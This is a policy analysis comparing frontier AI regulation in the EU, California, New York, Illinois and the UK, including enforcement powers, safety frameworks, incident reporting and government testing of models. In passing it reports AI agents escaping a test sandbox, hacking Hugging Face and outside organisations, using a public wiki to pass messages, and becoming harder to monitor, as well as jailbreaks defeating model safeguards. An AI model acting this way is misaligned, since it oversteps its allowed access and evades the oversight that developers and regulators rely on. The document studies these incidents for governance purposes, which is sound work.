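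A more serious worry is how much the finished code leaves to developers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide which disclosures are relevant and which justifications are adequate, and that value judgements are then presented as technical ones. The published safety report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives an example. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test of dangerous abilities didn't show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is cautious because it risks overestimating the danger. But this was a value judgement about which mistake is worse, and nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as one. According to the same report, the model's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI still released the model, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning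 its tendency to behave as its developers intend.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that each company has to state its choice and outsiders can compare them. Lena doesn't want regulators to decide the answers, and thinks it too optimistic to ask them to set safety standards when the technology moves so fast. The list seems an easy improvement to make in the next version of the code, though it would not settle who is right when two companies choose differently.

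The best answer to the charge of self-regulation is that the AI Act lets the Commission overrule a company that sets its risk threshold too high, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. To use that power, the Commission needs enough staff and the will to investigate.

### The powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could talk to developers about their duties but could not punish them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 in the Commission's online edition of the act, the Commission can demand the documents that the act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can require access to the model, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

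Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrections and safeguards, and can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. However, it can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission must therefore test the model first, or have somebody test it, and can't rely on press reports or a worrying answer from the company instead.

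Article 93 also contains the act's most direct way to turn a promise into a rule. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting any measure. If, during these talks, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission can issue a decision that makes the offer legally binding on that developer and close the matter. This requires no new statute or trial.

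Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales would face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with California's $2,500 per violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which is an easier standard to meet than the knowledge that California's anti-hacking act requires. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include breaching the duties themselves, giving false or incomplete answers, and refusing access to a model.

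A very small group does all of this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. By the autumn the AI Office's safety unit had about 40, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside help should make up some of the difference. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. But 40 people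 can't closely read every model report, check the companies' tests and prepare a contested case all at once, so in practice they will have to take most of what developers tell them on trust.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they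 monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

These are good questions, and most of them follow the code of practice. They didn't necessarily go to the companies with the biggest problems. Virkkunen said the Commission sent some developers no request because it was already in close dialogue with them, and KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the August requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. A regulator with 40 people may well learn more from a cooperative company by talking to it, but the company can't be fined for a false answer it gives informally.

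That summer's incidents made that approach hard to maintain. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Google disclosed a similar case in September, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. In October Virkkunen disclosed formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting.

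By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to a report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

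Critics think this is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups have written an open letter to the European Council urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the information requests followed by evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their compute and test results. The pace looks less bad compared with California's. The state took nearly four months after the July attack to sue OpenAI, even though it used decades-old laws. Verification is more important than speed, because without it a faster AI Office would mostly receive companies' unverified claims sooner.

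### Does the act cover a test that goes wrong?

The act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during internal tests, so any case against either company will have to deal with this exemption. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that legal experts have questioned the act's reach.

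The Commission can still argue that the exemption does not remove everything that happens before release. Article 55 obliges developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would have very little effect if all pre-release work were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits planned trials much better than an experiment that got out by accident, so the Commission would be unwise to rely on it.

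OpenAI can also argue that although its duties already applied in July, the Commission's power to fine did not. The Commission might get around this by focusing on what OpenAI did afterwards, such as how promptly it reported incidents and whether it changed its safeguards. KIberblick notes that OpenAI filed an incident report in a separate case, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and that Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. The date could matter a good deal because the deadline is counted in days.

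On balance, the word "development" makes the Commission's reading reasonable, but a court could easily reject it. The EU's rules would then be weakest for the most experimental models, which companies test with the fewest safeguards.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The act also regulates high-risk systems, which are AI systems used where mistakes can seriously harm people. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and assisting in surgery. Developers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside regulated products.

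The EU relied on harmonised standards, rather than a code of practice, to fill in these duties. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it by consensus among national delegations, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates the presumption of conformity only after that publication. The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed the date by a wide margin. Experts from many countries take years to agree even on standards for familiar products, and here they had to decide what counts as adequate human oversight of a system that sorts job applications.

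Companies were therefore heading for a deadline without an accepted way to meet it. A large one could have hired lawyers and made its best guess, but a small maker of recruitment software would have struggled. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties until the standards and other support were ready, with a final cut-off. The law that followed is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It dropped the link to readiness and set fixed dates:

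| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the first of the old deadlines, so a company that had prepared on time had spent the money earlier than necessary. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

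The code explains much of the difference. It was ready for developers to follow after about ten months, while the standards were still unfinished after three years. The comparison is a little unfair to the standards bodies, because a standard has to support a legal presumption and cover thousands of products, while the code only has to guide a few dozen companies. The EU could also have avoided the delay, because the act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, and following these gives the same presumption. The EU postponed the duties instead, so people whose job applications go through these systems will wait sixteen months longer for the protection. Since the new dates no longer depend on the standards, the Commission may face the same choice again in 2027.

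## US state laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The laws in California and Illinois also protect employees who report safety concerns. All three laws make a company's own promises enforceable, but the states don't write tests or set an acceptable level of risk. Developers in the European Union also set their own risk thresholds, but the European Commission can overrule them, and no official in these states has that power.

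A developer's framework might say that before each release it will test whether the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and will withhold the model if it can. A developer that skipped this test risked embarrassment when the promise was only a Seoul commitment, but under California's SB 53 it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The law holds each developer to its own framework, so a competitor that promises only a short microbiology quiz can comply with a much weaker test.

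### Why SB 1047 failed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, as they do now, but also take reasonable care against severe harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the bill had larger penalties than SB 53 and required developers to act against misuse of their models by other people. This would have been hard for companies that release their weights openly, since they can't supervise how others use a downloaded model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and pledges, describes the shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial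 provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown requirement.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill and called its underlying concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of the technology, as quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Other critics worried that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date, because it could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

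The compute threshold can't fully explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty to prevent harm and the liability that came with it.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report bases its recommendations on "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

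Most of the material for such a law already existed in the companies' own frameworks and the Seoul commitments. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

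As passed, California's SB 53 relies heavily on trusting developers and includes few ways to check whether they deserve that trust. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed both provisions to satisfy opponents, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million.

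### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. However, the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it isn't clear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to comply.

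The law is about **catastrophic risk**, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition excludes discrimination and disinformation, which the Hiroshima code covers.

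A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Several come almost directly from the Seoul commitments, including how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. Others are more about management, such as who makes sure staff follow the framework and how the company responds to incidents. The most important addition is the risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Seoul text was mainly about deployment, and a model can do damage well before it is deployed. But the law has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high, so a developer is legally bound by such a promise only if it puts one in its framework.

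The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, would have to publish its reasons but wouldn't need permission.

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, along with the results and how much outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

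**Incident reports** go to the same office, within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
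- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to produce such deception

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. This ban is narrower than the consumer protection law that Attorney General Rob Bonta has used against OpenAI, but it gives him a rule written specifically for such statements. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

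Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents have special **whistleblower** protection. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no law. If they sue over retaliation and show that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update. Other employees have none of these protections and must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Limiting eligibility this way seems a poor choice, because a law without audits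 depends more than most on reports from insiders.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%.

**Federal rules** may replace SB 53's requirements for reporting incidents. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Federal guidance that is normally non-binding could therefore become enforceable through state law. Developers must still publish and follow a safety framework unless Congress overrides that duty.

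### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in 2026 cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

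The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53 but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point to the office's power to make rules as another departure from California. The office can add requirements to report or publish information without new legislation. The act has no whistleblower section.

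Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, though the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

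| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes it "in detail" | Describes the company's approach |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
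| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | State duties, if the federal rules also require audits |

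All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and each gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent danger to life. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed this emerging approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Dougherty (2026) cites an estimate by the three states' lawmakers that their states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Developers don't usually train a separate model for each state, so an audit for Illinois will probably examine much the same framework that a company uses in California.

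### The first year in California

In an early dispute over what a company had promised, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for extra protection against a model acting on its own once the model was highly capable at hacking. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

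This defence is awkward because OpenAI wrote the framework. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule. Under the act, only the attorney general can take the question to a judge, so The Midas Project cannot. Still, the group could make a specific accusation only because the framework was public, and OpenAI had to respond with an interpretation that people can hold it to next time.

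The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much bigger test of SB 53, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so under the law's definitions only deception of the developer could apply. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but that isn't necessarily deception, and they did it during a test of their hacking ability. A lawyer could reply that the test wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI, but would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

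The EU's code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable in itself, but California's rule makes a loss of control reportable only after someone has been hurt. That is a strange choice for a law meant to collect early evidence. Aviation regulators learn much from near misses, and if the allegations in Bonta's lawsuit are right, OpenAI has had many.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The pact would be another pledge, although these lawmakers came from the states that had gone furthest in turning pledges into law.

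Even when an incident is reportable, the state may learn little from the report, which needs to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. With AI agents, the evidence is mostly logs of what they did, which a company could delete before anyone asked for them.

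The Carnegie study, published in November, describes several basic questions as still unsettled after a year: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but say that California needs a stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group behind "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Because these ties gave them good reason to present the approach as a success, their view that verification needs work is more persuasive.

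### Can a company write itself an easy framework?

One objection to all three laws is that each company decides how demanding its framework will be, so it can promise very little and still keep its promises. The laws may even encourage this, because the attorney general can now sue over each specific commitment.

SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments relied on embarrassment to enforce publication, and not every signatory published one. Publication can put some pressure on companies to write a strong framework, because researchers, journalists and customers can notice a weak one. A company must also address all ten matters, and it can't quietly delete a safeguard. But the law does much less about a company that publishes a weak framework and is willing to accept the criticism.

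Audits address the difficulty of checking whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check compliance every year, which should make it much harder for a developer to promise a test and skip it. They will check whether the developer met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. A developer that promised the microbiology quiz would pass by giving the quiz. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors each year. The state normally receives a redacted version of the report. California is now considering mandatory audits again, although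 its lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The ban on false statements and the duty to follow the framework together bar a developer from advertising strict tests while running lax ones. But the ban, like consumer protection law, can do little about a framework that is merely vague.

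So the objection is largely right about strictness. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute study of the three laws, nevertheless argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, where they might be obsolete in a year, but a weaker reason to let each company decide how much to promise, since a regulator can update its rules much faster than a legislature can.

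New York is in the best position to make companies' safety frameworks more specific. A company that only promised to assess risks as appropriate would probably fail the state's requirement to describe its methods in detail. The new office could also adopt a rule requiring every developer to name its tests and the results that would stop a release. Companies would still choose their own pass marks, but anyone could compare them.

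## Government testing by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, but the state won't test models itself. The British and American governments employ scientists to test frontier models, at AISI in London and at CAISI in the US Commerce Department. No law requires developers to give these institutes access, so both depend on agreements with the companies. These agreements gave them access to new models long before any legislature could have required it, but companies are free to ignore what the institutes find.

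### How an institute tests a model without a statute

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after release, and it would work with its British counterpart, AISI, to advise them on safety. AISI also has its own arrangements with developers.

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Some weeks before release, it gives an institute's staff access to the model, normally on the company's own servers so that the weights never leave. If the model refused a question about growing a pathogen, testers with an ordinary account couldn't tell whether it was unable to answer or only trained not to. They therefore want a version without the refusal training, and some view of the systems that monitor for misuse. In its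 2025 account of its work with the two institutes, OpenAI describes giving AISI both, though the company decided how much to share.

The tests mostly cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the ability to work without supervision, and how easily an attacker can get around a model's safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart ran their first joint test on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic received the findings before release, and a public report followed about a month later.

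Testing by agreement can work very well when the company wants to fix the fault. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Together they could have let an attacker take over the systems that the agent could reach, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. If the flaws had taken three months to fix, CAISI could have argued with OpenAI, told other officials or gone public, but it could not have stopped the launch. An institute that publicly embarrasses a developer may also lose early access to the next model.

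*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, describes the same limits. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that anybody will act when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* that AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. That is a valuable warning for people who defend British networks, but AISI has no power to restrict either tool.

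The institutes' lack of legal power can make companies more open with them. A research institute can often talk directly to a company's engineers, whereas lawyers usually handle a regulator's questions because a careless answer can lead to a fine. A company may also be more willing to hand over a version of its model without safeguards if the worst consequence is an unwelcome report. Any law that made testing compulsory would need to preserve this openness.

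### Britain's promised law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won the election, ministers said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body independent of ministers. They never introduced the bill, and the plans lapsed in 2026.

After OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Ten days later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up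 of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with the power to enforce it.

Narayan resisted, saying at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. So he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument would be weak even if he were right about copyright, because most of the models British people use come from the United States and China, and a ban on training them in Britain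 doesn't make them safer to use there.

### The October 2026 measures

By October the government was more open to legislation, but only through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including AI agents that escape human oversight. They also said they would look at how companies could report near misses, and would support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Officials had begun planning for a major incident involving agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

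Near-miss reporting would improve on California's law, under which a loss of control counts as a critical incident only after someone is hurt. But the government had not yet decided who would report, to whom, and about what. Narayan also told developers they should not release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, though no British law required them to comply.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), who opposes the amendment, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their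 systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

Both accounts can be right, because an amendment that leaves the detail for later can permit far more than ministers intend to do. If Smith reads the amendment correctly, the government was asking Parliament for the power to compel some tests. But that power would depend on a model's connection to an essential service, so it wouldn't create a general duty to test every frontier model before release.

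Smith's complaint about the process is harder to dismiss, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving very little time to scrutinise a power over the whole industry. A separate AI bill would have given MPs longer to debate it.

### The ten gaps

The business committee opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how they work with AISI. *Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November and lists ten things missing from Britain's arrangements:

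1. definitions of the harms and levels of risk that society will accept
2. a legal power to obtain access to models
3. independent checks on companies' safety claims
4. sufficient controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company
5. evidence of safety before release
6. compulsory reporting of incidents
7. a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
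9. adequate routes to liability and compensation
10. sufficient protection for whistleblowers

The European Union already has rules on several of these, including access, incident reports and the power to withdraw a model. California's rules partly cover incidents and whistleblowers. Britain has the expertise to test a model but cannot force a developer to submit one.

Filling one gap would often achieve little unless another were filled too. If AISI had a legal right to test the biology model and found that it could guide a novice through most of the work, somebody would still need the power to stop the release. That person would also need to know how much risk was too much, or the company could reasonably call the decision arbitrary. The committee assigns these decisions to the government, which is accountable to Parliament, rather than to the scientists. That seems right, since AISI can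 measure how much a model helps a novice but has no special authority to decide how much help the public should tolerate.

The committee thinks no single law could do everything, so it proposes targeted rules for known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention, which Britain could pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. It also accepts that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, thinks this is a reason not to legislate.

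### Would a compulsory test cost Britain access?

On 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it legislated. He said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies but no rules. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to Guardian reporting that Constantin summarises.

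The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for nearly the opposite at a conference in Doha. She wanted an established requirement that independent researchers see advanced models before commercial release, like the safety assessments for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. She didn't necessarily want a British statute, though, and Reynolds could agree with her aim while insisting that governments pursue it together.

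Reynolds is right that Britain has little bargaining power. It has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and is a much smaller market than the European Union. A company facing a slow or unpredictable British test could release its model elsewhere first. Even a few weeks' delay could matter a good deal to a hospital or bank defending itself against hackers who already have the model.

However, the available figures suggest that stricter rules delay or prevent few releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Developers had delayed or withheld 7% of models in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain most of its 7%. If the EU's stricter rules caused the whole difference, they would account for about four delayed or withheld models in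 every hundred.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. Other EU digital laws can also delay a product, so the AI Act's share of the delays would be smaller. Developers have more reason to accept rules in a market of about 450 million people than in Britain's smaller one, so similar British rules might drive more of them away. A minor update also counts as much in the percentages as the world's best hacking model. Still, the figures suggest that Britain would be far from cut off.

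In June 2026 the US government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's newest public model, and British users lost access along with everyone else. This is the clearest case of Britain losing access to a frontier model, and British law played no part in it. Britain could avoid every rule that might annoy a developer and still lose access because of a US government decision. This also makes AISI's position more delicate than Reynolds's argument implies. The Cabinet Office announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that AISI may now need more than the companies' consent to test their models.

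Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, has replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since Parliament also sets terms for imported cars and medicines. But the seller has to think the market is worth the trouble, and for AI that depends on the terms. A duty to give AISI a few weeks' access to a model would add little burden for a company that already does so voluntarily, while giving a British official a veto over the release would be a much bigger deterrent.

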